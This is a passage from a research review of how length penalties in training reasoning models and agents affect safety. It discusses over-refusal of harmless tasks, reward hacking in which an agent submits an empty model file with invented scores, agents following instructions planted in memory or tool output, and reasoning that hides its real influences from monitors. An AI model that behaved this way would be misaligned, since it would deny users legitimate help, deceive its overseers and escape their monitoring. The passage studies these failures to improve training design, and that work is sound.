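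That training could account for much of the loss. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied chat models that developers had turned into reasoning models by training them on harmless maths, science or code. The share of 313 harmful requests that received harmful answers rose from less than 5% before this training to between 60% and 95% after it, even though one of the models was trained on only a thousand examples.

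When Yong and Bach asked the reasoning models whether each request was safe, the models still correctly called 95% to 99% of them unsafe. Tang and colleagues similarly found agents that recognized risky actions but took them anyway. In their reasoning, Yong and Bach's models often justified helping by assuming that the user was a researcher or was writing fiction, although the user hadn't said so. When Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to one model's training data, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests.

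Qwen3-8B was already a reasoning model, so further maths training may have changed it less than it changed these chat models. But, as in the spelling test, comparing a model trained to reason more briefly only with the original can't separate the effect of the length penalty from that of the training that came with it.

The two researchers who ran that test avoided the problem in their study of refusals. They gave 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception to two versions of each of three small models, one trained on maths with a length penalty and the other without. A language model then sorted the responses into terse refusals, refusals with an explanation, compliance with caveats and full compliance.

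All three penalized models gave terse refusals more often than their controls, by roughly three, five and eight percentage points, and gave fewer refusals with an explanation. The researchers had expected full compliance to rise as well, since simply answering is also a short way to respond, but it changed very little, and not in the same direction in every model.

This is better evidence about length penalties than the L1 comparison, because the models being compared had the same maths training. It suggests the penalty changed how the models refused much more than how often they refused. It doesn't prove that maths training caused L1's losses, since the two studies used different models, requests and penalties. A stronger penalty might also do damage that this one didn't.

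### Refusals settled before the reasoning starts

Refusals might survive a length penalty because they depend very little on the written reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this on four open models, including Qwen3-8B. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would refuse, using only the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which counts refusals and compliance equally, was 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

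Ri and colleagues then cut the reasoning off partway and had the model finish its answer eight times. When they kept the first fifth of the reasoning, the eight answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. The reasoning sometimes went back and forth between refusing and helping, but most of these changes had no measurable effect on the outcome.

They also compared each model with its reasoning on and off. The model's usual decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With reasoning on, three of the four models, including Qwen3-8B, tended to comply more with both kinds. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, tended to refuse more of both.

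If that is how refusals work, a length penalty can remove little useful deliberation from them, which fits the controlled result on fraud and deception. Refusal tests would also be a poor way to measure how a penalty affects deliberation in general, because a model can pass them without deliberating much.

### When the model has to work out the harm

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) spread the parts of a harmful aim through a text and ended with a neutral request, so that a model could recognize the aim only by putting the parts together. Most of the 15 models they tested almost always responded safely when the text stated the harmful request outright, but did so much less often when they had to infer it.

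Fu and colleagues then varied the effort level of GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The table shows how often it responded safely when it had to infer the harmful aim.

| Effort level | Safe responses, no surrounding text | Safe responses, 64,000 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

The reasoning of a smaller model in the same family suggests why. At low effort, the model pieced the parts together but failed to recognize the result as harmful in 72.7% of cases. At high effort, with about twelve times as much reasoning, this fell to 13.0%. Lost ability doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because more effort should make a model better at piecing together the harmful aim, and the smaller model pieced together harmless aims of the same kind at least 95% of the time.

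An agent may have to combine several facts before it can see a danger, such as a backup schedule in one file and a directory name in another. Fu and colleagues found that safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high, averaged over three context lengths. This is the strongest result for critics of length penalties in this group of studies, but it comes from changing a setting on a finished model, not from training one with a penalty. The step from medium to high effort more than doubled the length of the reasoning, so a moderate length penalty might keep most of the benefit, though it would still give up some safety.

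### When reasoning makes an agent easier to mislead

More reasoning doesn't always help an agent. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday errands in simulated food delivery, in-store services and travel booking while an attacker tried to make them break a safety rule, for example by planting false information in their memory or in a tool's output. For four models, it compared versions with and without explicit reasoning.

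When the attacker altered the agent's governing instructions, reasoning made the attack more likely to succeed for every model in every setting. The largest increase was 42 percentage points, for Qwen-Plus in travel booking. Reasoning also made most attacks that used false tool output more likely to succeed. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents trusted these sources and used their reasoning to justify following the planted instructions.

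For other attacks, the effect of reasoning varied by model. With reasoning on, false memories misled Claude Haiku 4.5 eight percentage points less often in each setting. Misleading user requests succeeded 2 to 16 points less often against Kimi-K2, but 14 to 30 points more often against Qwen-Plus. Each combination of setting and attack had only 50 tasks, so a two-point change is a single task, but the larger changes are hard to dismiss as chance.

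These results weaken the assumption that agents check an action when they reason before taking it. An agent that accepts a false statement that a directory is obsolete can reason at length about how to delete it. However, *Risky-Bench* compared reasoning with no reasoning, while a length penalty usually leaves some reasoning. The penalty might remove the justifications and keep the useful doubts, or do the reverse.

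### Refusing a request and pausing before a step

In nearly all the refusal tests, the user asks for something the model should refuse to do. In the directory task, the request is reasonable and refusing it would be a failure. The agent should carry on but check before the deletion.

A harmful request usually contains the evidence of harm, so a model can decide to refuse before it writes any reasoning. But when an agent is deciding whether to delete something, the evidence against doing so may be in a file it hasn't opened, so it has to check for a problem before it has seen any sign of one. A model trained with a length penalty could therefore keep all its refusals but stop looking for that file.

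The closest experiment to this problem comes from Microsoft researchers. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained agents to plan each action, optionally write a separate safety check, and then act or refuse. Another language model compared complete trajectories and preferred the safer and more appropriate ones, which earned a trajectory up to 3 points. A well-formed trajectory earned up to 2 more. The length penalty on a turn of L tokens was

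max(0, (L − 400) / 400)

Before training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 1,172 tokens per turn on harmless tasks, which would incur a penalty of 1.93, large on that scale. After training it averaged 262, which would incur no penalty. It refused 89% of harmful tasks, up from 86%, and fewer attacks that planted instructions in its input succeeded. But it also refused 23% of harmless tasks, up from 13%, so better recognition of harmful tasks doesn't fully explain the change.

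An agent can reason far less and still refuse harmful tasks, at least when training also rewards safety. Agarwal and colleagues didn't train a version without the length penalty, so the penalty's separate effect is unknown. Refusal rates also vary between training runs, ranging from 75% to 94% of harmful tasks across six repeats with another model.

The shortened Qwen3-4B agent wrote the separate safety check on only 0.1% of turns. Agarwal and colleagues say it did its safety reasoning in its ordinary thinking instead. That is possible, but we can't tell from its refusal rate whether it still considered the consequences of particular actions.

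Agarwal and colleagues came closer to measuring this with PrivacyLens, which tests whether an agent reveals private information while doing an ordinary task. Phi-4, whose turns had become 20% to 24% shorter on AgentHarm, leaked information in 32% of cases, down from 38%. Most of that improvement came from giving less helpful responses. Among helpful responses, the leak rate hardly changed, from 42% to 41%, so Phi-4 was no more careless with private information after its turns got shorter. The researchers didn't report this test for Qwen3-4B, whose reasoning had shrunk much more.

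## Whether a skipped judgement shows in the written reasoning

An agent that skips a check might leave a record of why. If it writes "this step is routine" before deleting a directory, a developer can search the logs for such remarks, find the wrong ones and correct the training. But the remark also uses tokens, so a length penalty could remove it along with the check, leaving only the deletion in the log.

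Researchers have mostly studied this with exam questions. They plant something that changes a model's answer, then look at whether the model acknowledges it.

### The hint test

In the hint test, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, once as written and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors answer C. If the model picks B the first time and C the second, the hint probably changed its answer. A grader then reads the model's written reasoning for C, and the score is the share of switched answers in which the model acknowledged the hint. The test is useful because researchers know what probably caused the switch, whereas nobody knows what caused an ordinary action by an agent. However, a model that answers inconsistently will sometimes switch to C by chance and have no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

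Arora and Zanette ran this test on their own models. Before length training, the model mentioned the hint in 62.2% of switched answers. The versions trained to be brief mentioned it in 48.0% to 58.3%, and a model that doesn't reason at length did so in 30.1%. They counted a mention whenever the text contained "Stanford" or "Professor".

The two researchers who ran the spelling and refactoring tests got the opposite result. They used 5,000 exam questions and several kinds of hint, and had a language model judge whether the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer. In both of the small models they trained, the reasoning did this more often as the length penalty got stronger and as the number of training steps grew. It also did this more often with stronger penalties in the models that Arora and Zanette had trained.

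A third study found neither pattern. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, report that MacDermott and colleagues (2025) penalized word count and saw no consistent effect on monitorability. (CoT is short for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, and monitorability is how well someone reading it can detect a particular behavior.)

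### How mentions can fall while admissions rise

The first two results can both be true of the same model, because a model can mention a hint without stating that it relied on it. It might write that the professor prefers C but that it should think for itself, and then choose C. A word search counts that as a mention, but the stricter grader doesn't accept it as an acknowledgement of reliance. The table uses invented numbers for 100 switched answers.

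| What the model writes | Mentions the hint? | Admits relying on it? | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the hint | No | No | 38 | 50 |
| The hint, followed by a claim to decide independently | Yes | No | 42 | 15 |
| The hint as a reason for the answer | Yes | Yes | 20 | 35 |

Mentions fall from 62 to 50, so a developer who searches the logs for anything suspicious will find 12 fewer answers. But admissions rise from 20 to 35 and misleading denials become less common, which makes the reasoning more useful to a developer who wants to know what caused an answer.

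The two researchers largely reproduced Arora and Zanette's figures with the word search, but only after trying the hint in different places in the prompt. Its position changed the scores considerably, and their main experiment put it in the middle of the question. The grading rule therefore may not explain the whole disagreement.

### How much of the rise comes from shorter answers

Admissions may have risen only because short answers already contained them more often and training made the model write more short answers. To test this, the researchers took the original model's admission rate at each answer length and calculated what its overall rate would have been if its answers had been as short as the trained model's.

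Suppose the original model mentions relying on the hint in 60% of short answers and 40% of long ones, and writes equal numbers of each. Its overall rate is 50%. If training makes 90% of its answers short and changes nothing else, the rate should rise to 58%. If the measured rate is 70%, shorter answers explain 8 points of the 20-point rise, leaving 12 points, or 60% of the rise, unexplained. In the real experiment, about 59% of the rise was unexplained for the version of Qwen3-4B trained with the strongest penalty.

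The length penalty may not account for all of that 59%, because the comparison is with the model before any reinforcement learning, as in the spelling test. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite earlier work by Anthropic researchers in which training on outcomes alone made models' reasoning more faithful at first, before the improvement levelled off.

The researchers looked for a cause but found no convincing one. They also warn that the trend could reverse. At every stage of training, admissions were most common within the same range of lengths, and a stronger penalty might make answers shorter than that range. They couldn't test this because they couldn't shorten the model's output much below 15% of its original length.

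### What a monitor misses when reasoning gets very short

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested a very tight length budget. They trained three small models on about 2,200 maths problems, limiting length with a hard cut-off, a reward for being shorter than other answers to the same problem, or L1's requested lengths. A second model, the monitor, then read only the reasoning and judged whether planted information had influenced the answer. The monitor's score combines how often it detects real influence with how often it correctly finds none, and a perfect score is 1.

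When the planted information was the user's opinions, the monitor did almost as well after training as before. No score fell by more than 0.08, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The shortest reasoning still began by summarizing the user's views and relating the answer to them.

The monitor did worse on medical questions with a planted sentence claiming that most colleagues, or most doctors, favored a particular wrong answer. Its score fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models, but by more than 0.2 for all three models trained with L1 and a 512-token target. For the Qwen3-4B version, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

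In one of these questions, a teenager on two psychiatric drugs develops a fever and rigid muscles after surgery. The right answer is dantrolene, but the planted sentence says doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. The original Qwen3-8B chose cyproheptadine and gave the planted sentence as its reason. The L1 version also chose it but gave clinical reasons. Among the answers that matched the planted suggestion, the monitor classified 40% of the L1 version's as ignoring the suggestion, compared with 6% of the original model's.

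Qwen3-4B more often kept the planted sentence but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on medical grounds. Such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A word search would count them all as mentions, so a high rate of mentions doesn't guarantee that the reasoning shows what caused the answer. An agent's log could mislead a developer in the same way if the agent deleted a directory out of habit and wrote a plausible technical reason for it.

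The loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on its final length. The tightest L1 version of Olmo3-7B wrote more than a version of Qwen3-8B trained with a hard cut-off, but it scored 0.49, while the Qwen3-8B version scored 0.83. Developers therefore can't rely on one token count as a safe minimum for every model.

A length penalty can also make reasoning harder to read without removing its content. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a model that had to keep track of coin flips. Under a length penalty, it used abbreviations that made it unclear what it was reasoning about. In MacDermott and colleagues' study, some models got around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. This probably worked because the penalty counted words, and Chinese has no spaces between them.

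### Whether the reasoning predicts what the model does next

A developer who reads an agent's reason for skipping a check also wants to know whether the agent will act on the same reason next time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested something similar by showing other models one of the trained model's answers and asking them to predict its answer to a closely related case. They made each prediction with and without the original reasoning. The value of the reasoning is then

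gain = (a_with − a_without) / (1 − a_without)

where a is the share of correct predictions. If the reasoning raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33% of the possible improvement.

The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 trained versions. On Olmo3-7B, L1 cut the reasoning by about 70% and reduced the gain from 38.4% to around 21%. Most of these losses occurred because the models answered less consistently, which no explanation could have offset. Given patient records, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and ruled it out for 99% of the others. With a 1,000-token target, the model predicted diabetes for 91% of the first group, about half of those with borderline glucose and a quarter of those with normal levels. Glucose was still the main risk factor in its reasoning.

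If this carries over to agents, an agent could write a sensible rule about when to check a deletion but follow it only some of the time. But shorter reasoning doesn't necessarily cause this. Rewarding Qwen3-8B for answers that were shorter than its others cut its reasoning by 65%, and the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

### Code left out without a word

The hint test differs from a skipped check because the hint is text in the prompt that the model can mention. When an agent fails to consider something, there may be no such text.

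The refactoring test, in which the compressed model often left out methods it only had to copy, is closer to this situation. The two researchers had a language model read the reasoning for signs of a decision to leave code out, and it couldn't detect any. The same kind of training that made models more open about hints had also produced an omission that didn't show in the reasoning. The model may have just stopped copying, without making a decision it could have written down.

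This is more relevant to agents than the hint results, but the evidence is slight. It comes from two coding tasks and one small model, and the user could have found the omission by comparing the new code with the old.

Agents that take forbidden shortcuts often explain why in their written reasoning. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with files and commands, and used logs of their actions to detect cheating. The models most often cheated by getting around required steps, for example by skipping a verification or inventing an intermediate result. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit rationale.

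DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report how well it performed. It noticed that the checking program never opened the model file, so it submitted an empty one with invented scores. It wrote in its reasoning that it should prioritize a valid submission "given time constraints". A developer who found that remark would still have to recognize it as a problem, because the agent presented the shortcut as a practical choice.

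In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of cheating episodes had an explicit rationale in the agent's reasoning. Someone reading only the reasoning would have missed the other 28%, which Thaman found because the logs also recorded commands and file changes. The benchmark didn't test length penalties, so we don't know whether a penalty would lower the 72%. The figure also may not apply to skipped checks, because an agent may have to work out how to cheat step by step but can skip a check without working anything out.

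### When there is no reasoning to read

According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's reasoning can reveal misbehavior far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs, and longer reasoning is easier to monitor. If an agent acts with an empty reasoning block, the monitor can check only the action.

An empty reasoning block is a weak warning sign because efficient agents, such as those trained with RACE, leave so many. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, leaves the reasoning block empty at 600 of them, and should have deliberated at one of those 600. A developer looking for that step might have to examine up to 600 actions. Even after finding it, the developer couldn't tell from the empty block whether the agent had a false belief, acted out of habit or had learned to avoid the check, and each might need a different correction.

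The developer could ask the agent afterwards. The two researchers tried this in the hint test. They asked each model whether the hint had been a significant input, then asked the question in a negated form so that a tendency to say yes wouldn't distort the result. The penalized model more often reported using the hint than the original did, even when both read the same reasoning, written by the original model. But that result was for answers whose reasoning had mentioned the hint. An agent asked about a step with an empty block has no written reasoning to consult, so it may give a plausible reason unrelated to why it skipped the check.

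## The case for building consequence into the reward

If an agent's reasoning block is empty, a developer has little to correct afterward. Developers could design the reward so that the agent saves tokens on safe steps but still deliberates before dangerous ones. An ordinary length penalty can't do this because it penalizes every token equally, whether the next action is a file read or a deletion.

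Some evidence suggests that agents respond to this kind of repair. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that could call a tool while the user was still speaking. In one training run, the reward gave no credit for early calls, and on one type of question the share of tasks with an early call fell from 100% to 21%, even as accuracy rose. After the developers restored that credit and retrained the agent, the share was 61%, with no loss of overall accuracy. Ordinary rewards also give no credit for checking before a deletion, although harm is rarer than an early tool call and harder to detect.

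### Saving tokens under a limit on harm

One design is to use as few tokens as possible while keeping the average harm per task below a limit. Researchers usually train for such a goal with a multiplier, a weight on harm that changes during training. The agent maximizes

success − λ · tokens − μ · harm

where λ is the price of a token and μ is the multiplier. After each batch of rollouts, the multiplier changes:

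μ ← max(0, μ + η · (average harm − d))

Here d is the limit on harm and η sets how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the agent does more harm than the limit allows and falls when the agent does less. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says this is often the most practical way to train under constraints. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a standard version for language models, which maximizes helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a threshold.

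In the break-even example, deliberating cut failed deletions from 2% to 0.5% for a length penalty of 0.03. Suppose the success score misses these failures, but a separate harm detector catches them and the limit is 1%. The multiplier starts at zero, so the agent doesn't deliberate and does harm in 2% of deletions. The multiplier then rises until it reaches 2, where preventing 1.5 failures per hundred deletions is worth the 0.03 penalty on each. Training should stay near that point, with the agent deliberating before about two-thirds of deletions. If the agent can tell which deletions are riskier, it will do best by deliberating before those.

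The developer decides how many lost directories to accept and doesn't have to put a value on each one. But the detector still has to register the losses, because harm it misses leaves the multiplier at zero.

The closest published test uses wrong answers in place of harm. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained models on grade-school maths with brevity as the main goal and correctness as one of the constraints. Their largest model (seven billion parameters) answered 88.7% of problems correctly, using 257 tokens on average. A version that combined the goals differently used only 120 tokens but got 73.1% right. A constraint can therefore stop a model from sacrificing accuracy for brevity, at least when mistakes are common and easy to grade.

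### What *Leash* and the budget-aware agents limit

*Leash* uses similar mathematics with the roles reversed. It maximizes correct answers while keeping average length below a target, and it raises the multiplier on its length penalty when answers run over. Accuracy can therefore fall to meet the length target. With a target of 8,000 tokens, a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition maths fell from 75.5% to 70.1%. With a target of 12,000, it fell by only about one point. *Leash* also clips every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable. A developer who added harm to that reward would have to change the clipping, because otherwise the penalty for losing a company's records could be no larger than the penalty for a wrong sum.

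More recently, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents on AppWorld with budgets for tokens, tool calls or steps. The agent sees its remaining budget at every turn. Two of their eleven training objectives use a learned penalty weight for exceeding each budget, but none of the eleven has a term for harm. Under a budget on tool calls, looking for a backup before a deletion would use up some of the agent's calls.

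Their work does offer a lesson for limits on harm. They keep a separate limit for each budget, because with one pooled limit an agent could overspend on tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. A pooled limit on harm has the same weakness. An agent that reads a thousand files safely and loses one directory has a low average harm, even if that was its only deletion. Separate limits for deletions, payments and messages would prevent the safe reads from offsetting the harmful deletion.

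### How much protection a limit gives

An agent trained with a limit on violations can learn to use the full amount allowed. Girgis and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or running its battery too low. They set the limit for each violation at 1%. In the version of the method they recommend, violations rose towards that rate as the multipliers adjusted. A company that allows an agent to lose one directory in a hundred should expect to lose about that many.

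Training also doesn't always reach the limit. In a driving simulation, Girgis and colleagues aimed for 99% compliance with several rules. Their best version stayed within the drivable area in 92.8% of the scenes based on real driving, up from 78.9% before reinforcement learning, and avoided at-fault collisions in 95.7%. It performed worse in a harder set of synthetic scenes.

An agent can stay within a limit on average and still break it at an important step. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can break a rule at particular steps while its total for the trajectory stays within bounds. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit, but that limit also holds only on average.

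Rare harm also makes the multiplier noisy. If the limit is one harmful rollout in a thousand and the agent is exactly at it, a batch of 500 rollouts will contain no harm about 61% of the time, so the multiplier will drift down in most batches and jump up in the others.

### Cheaper tokens before grave actions

The price of tokens could also depend on the step. If c_t is the consequence of step t, from 0 for harmless to 1 for catastrophic, the price of a token at that step is

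λ_t = λ · (1 − c_t)

With λ at 0.0001, the full penalty for 400 tokens of deliberation is 0.04. The table shows the discounted penalty at three levels of consequence. The last two columns show what the agent gains if deliberating prevents 1.5 failures per hundred, first when each failure lowers the reward by 1 and then when failures don't affect the reward.

| Step | Consequence | Price of 400 tokens | Gain if a failure loses 1 point | Gain if the harm does not count |
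|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 0.05 | 0.038 | −0.023 | −0.038 |
| Edit a file | 0.5 | 0.020 | −0.005 | −0.020 |
| Delete a directory | 0.95 | 0.002 | +0.013 | −0.002 |

The middle gain column supports this design. Every failure loses one point, which is far too small a penalty for a lost directory, but the agent still does best by deliberating only before the deletion. With these numbers, deliberating increases the net reward at any step where the consequence is above 0.625.

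The last column shows the design's main weakness, which is that removing the length penalty doesn't give the agent a reason to think. If the reward doesn't count the harm, deliberating before the deletion earns nothing, and even a penalty of 0.002 makes skipping it slightly better. At a consequence of exactly 1, the agent would be indifferent. It might keep a habit of checking that it had before training, but the reward wouldn't strengthen that habit or restore it once lost.

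One objection to reducing the length penalty before consequential steps is that a token costs the developer the same money before a deletion as before a file read. If the reward penalized every loss in full, a uniform length penalty would already produce the right amount of deliberation, and reducing it for some steps would only encourage the agent to overthink. The reduction makes sense as a correction for rewards that understate harm, as the usual score of 1 or 0 does.

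### Spreading one penalty over many steps

SwAP, a method for maths and coding models, already charges different parts of a model's reasoning at different rates. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide the reasoning into chunks of about 350 tokens. After each chunk, they measure how likely the model is to give the correct answer. If an answer of length L is longer than the target, which is the median length of the correct answers to the same question, the total penalty is

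P = λ · (L − L_target) / L_target

SwAP then divides P among the chunks. Let g_k be the change in the average log probability of the correct answer after chunk k. The chunk's share w_k and its reward r_k are

w_k ∝ exp(−g_k / τ)  and  r_k = Δ_k − P · w_k

The shares add up to 1. The constant τ sets how sharply they differ, and Δ_k is a bonus for making the correct answer more likely than at any earlier point. Chunks that bring the model closer to the answer get a smaller share of the penalty than chunks that do nothing.

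On a small model, SwAP cut average length by 56% and raised average accuracy from 42.3% to 46.5%. Deleting a high-scoring chunk and letting the model continue lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 1.3 points for a low-scoring chunk, which supports SwAP's measure of contribution. But dividing the penalty unequally among the chunks, rather than equally, mainly shortened answers, by about a fifth. It hardly changed accuracy, which was 46.3% with equal shares.

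A step's contribution to success is the wrong measure of its value when an agent is deciding whether to delete something. A check that confirms the deletion is safe doesn't make success more likely, so SwAP would give it one of the largest shares of the length penalty. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) measures value by the model's confidence, with a similar result. In answers that run over budget, its method penalizes passages the model wrote with low confidence, which could include doubts about whether to delete something.

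Replacing contribution with consequence looks simple, since it only requires substituting c_k for g_k. In the directory task, the two longer rollouts have 1,200 tokens each and the median is 1,000, so P is 0.2 when λ is 1, as in the SwAP experiments. The table shows P divided among the four steps, with τ at 0.25.

| Step | Reasoning tokens | Consequence | Share of the penalty | Share if length also counts |
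|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the files | 50 | 0.05 | 46% | 26% |
| Read the settings file | 50 | 0.05 | 46% | 26% |
| Edit the settings file | 500 | 0.5 | 8% | 43% |
| Delete the old directory | 400 | 0.95 | 1% | 6% |

The deletion is nearly exempt from the penalty, as intended, but the first two steps get over nine-tenths of it for only 100 tokens of reasoning. SwAP can ignore length because its chunks are all about the same size, whereas an agent's steps vary widely in length. Multiplying each share by the step's token count, as in the last column, gives a more sensible result.

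The way SwAP adds up rewards would also need to change. It sums them backwards, so each token also gets credit or blame for later chunks. The deletion comes last here, so it carries only its own share, but a risky step at the start of a task would also receive the penalties of every safe step after it.

The bonus Δ_k is harder to replace. SwAP computes it from the known correct answer, but no answer key lists the harm that a check prevented. A developer could run the agent with and without the check and compare the damage. For a single step, reliably distinguishing a 2% failure rate from 0.5% would take about 850 continuations with the check and 850 without it.

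### The nearest agent anyone has trained

Nobody appears to have published work on an agent trained with a per-token penalty that depends on the consequences of its actions. Agarwal and colleagues came closest. Their agents could write a safety check before acting, but the length penalty starts at 400 tokens per turn regardless of what the agent does in that turn.

A flat allowance like this needs no labels and would cover most of a 400-token check. But the agents didn't necessarily use it. Qwen3-4B ended up well under the allowance and almost never wrote a separate check. Phi-4 came closer to what consequence-based penalties should produce. Its safety checks shrank from 37 to 11 tokens per turn on harmless tasks and grew from 57 to 81 on harmful ones. But its safety didn't improve overall. It refused 88% of harmful tasks, down from 94%, and planted instructions misled it more often.

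The separate check seems to matter in at least one model. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without it, the model refused 59% of harmful tasks instead of 87%. That difference is larger than the variation between repeated runs. Since these were harmful requests, the result is little evidence of whether the same training would make an agent pause before a risky step in a legitimate task.

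### Why a larger penalty for harm may change nothing

All of these designs rely on harm lowering the reward. Making the penalty for harm very large can fail completely as a precaution under standard GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Take a group of G rollouts in which one does harm and loses D points while the others all earn the same reward r. The group average is r − D/G. The harmful rollout is therefore D(G − 1)/G below average, and each of the others is D/G above it. The standard deviation is

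√( [D²(G − 1)²/G² + (G − 1) · D²/G²] / G ) = D · √(G − 1) / G

Dividing by it gives

- the harmful rollout: −√(G − 1)
- each of the others: 1 / √(G − 1)

D no longer appears, so in a group of eight these are the −2.65 and +0.38 from the earlier example whether the loss is 1 or 100. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives −2.47 instead of −2.65, again regardless of the loss.) *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two rollouts, the result depends only on which one scored higher.

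The rewards of the other rollouts don't have to be equal for this to happen. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that no rollout's advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in size, and that as one loss grows, the differences among the remaining rollouts' advantages shrink to zero. A huge penalty therefore removes the distinction between a rollout that handled the rest of the task well and one that handled it badly.

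The division also cancels the discount on tokens, for the same reason that lowering α doesn't help. If all four rollouts of the directory task succeed and two of them deliberate before the deletion, those two get −1 and the others get +1, whether the penalty for deliberating is 0.002 or the full 0.04. A discount can work under this division only if the rollouts also differ in other ways, such as how much they reason before safe steps.

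Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed this kind of cancellation in agents, though with a different reward. The agents earned 10 points for completing a household task in a text simulation and a small bonus for predicting what they would see next. In groups where every attempt failed, the bonus could supply most of the difference between rollouts, and the division magnified that difference. With the bonus weighted at 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, the agent's success rate ended at 1% or less. Removing only the division restored performance to the level of training without the bonus.

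### Repairs to the scoring

The simplest repair is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. A loss of 100 then gives the harmful rollout in a group of eight an advantage of −87.5, while a difference of 0.002 in the length penalty stays tiny. Lamb and colleagues train this way, using a variant called Dr. GRPO. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, found that removing the division made training more stable when rewards were nearly all alike, as on easy tasks. A careful agent's rewards would usually be nearly alike too.

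Another variant, DAPO, keeps the division but skips groups in which every rollout earns the same reward, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. Rollouts rarely earn the same reward once it includes a length term, so the developer has to compare rewards before adding that term, as *FrogNano* does. Skipping groups may not be enough either. When Wang dropped the groups in which every rollout failed, the agent still ended up 9.9 points below the baseline.

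Without the division, one rare disaster can produce an enormous update and damage the agent's other abilities. Developers guard against this by limiting extreme values, as *Leash* does by clipping. Li, Tian and colleagues propose a smoother limit, designed for cases where an extreme reward is probably an error, but it would limit the penalty for a real catastrophe in the same way. The developer has to choose how much of the true loss to keep, because no setting gives both full weight to disasters and perfectly steady training.

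Another fix is to normalize each part of the reward separately and then add the results. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposed this for rewards such as accuracy, format and length. Girgis and colleagues do the same with their constraints, and this is the difference between their two maths models. When they combined everything before normalizing, raising a multiplier also changed the divisor, and in the driving test a rule could have nearly the maximum weight and still miss its target. *SafeDojo* (2026) normalizes separately for robots, with a multiplier on the safety cost.

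Separate normalization makes the weight on harm effective again, but that weight may need to be very large. Suppose four of the eight rollouts in each group check and four skip, checking always prevents the harm, and skipping causes it once in a thousand attempts. The length penalty favors skipping in every group, but only about one group in 250 contains any harm. For the average update to favor checking, harm needs about 660 times the weight of length, and with the usual combined score no weight would be enough.

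Weights also have practical limits. Liu and colleagues found that a model often optimizes for the easier goal even when the harder one has more weight, and brevity is much easier to learn than avoiding rare harm. They had more success when they rewarded brevity only in answers that met a standard on the harder goal. GDPO still shortened answers too much in the comparison by Girgis and colleagues, where the largest model averaged 127 tokens and 76.8% accuracy. For an agent, the condition could be that a rollout earns nothing for brevity if it did harm. This is sensible, but it makes no difference in groups where no rollout did harm.

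### Making rare hazards common in training

Developers can also put more hazards into the training tasks. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability that a group contains only successes or only failures, where p is the success rate:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

Nearly all groups of eight lack any contrast at a success rate of 99.9%, but only 43% do at 90%. More frequent harm has an effect because it produces losses in more groups, whereas a larger penalty only increases the size of each loss, which the division cancels.

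The hazards may have to be very common. The earlier figure of one failure in four applies if the division stays in place and skipped checks cause harm at random. If the hazard is instead a fixed part of certain tasks, every rollout that skips the check fails on those tasks, and none fails on the others. Groups of rollouts on tasks with a hazard then push training toward checking as hard as the other groups push against it, so more than half of the tasks would need a hazard.

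An agent that trains on so many hazards may expect them everywhere. If nothing distinguishes dangerous deletions from safe ones in advance, it will learn to check every deletion. That may be acceptable, but checking every edit would add many steps. Without the division, making a hazard a hundred times more common has the same effect on the average reward as making its loss a hundred times larger, so a developer who does both overstates the harm by a factor of 10,000.

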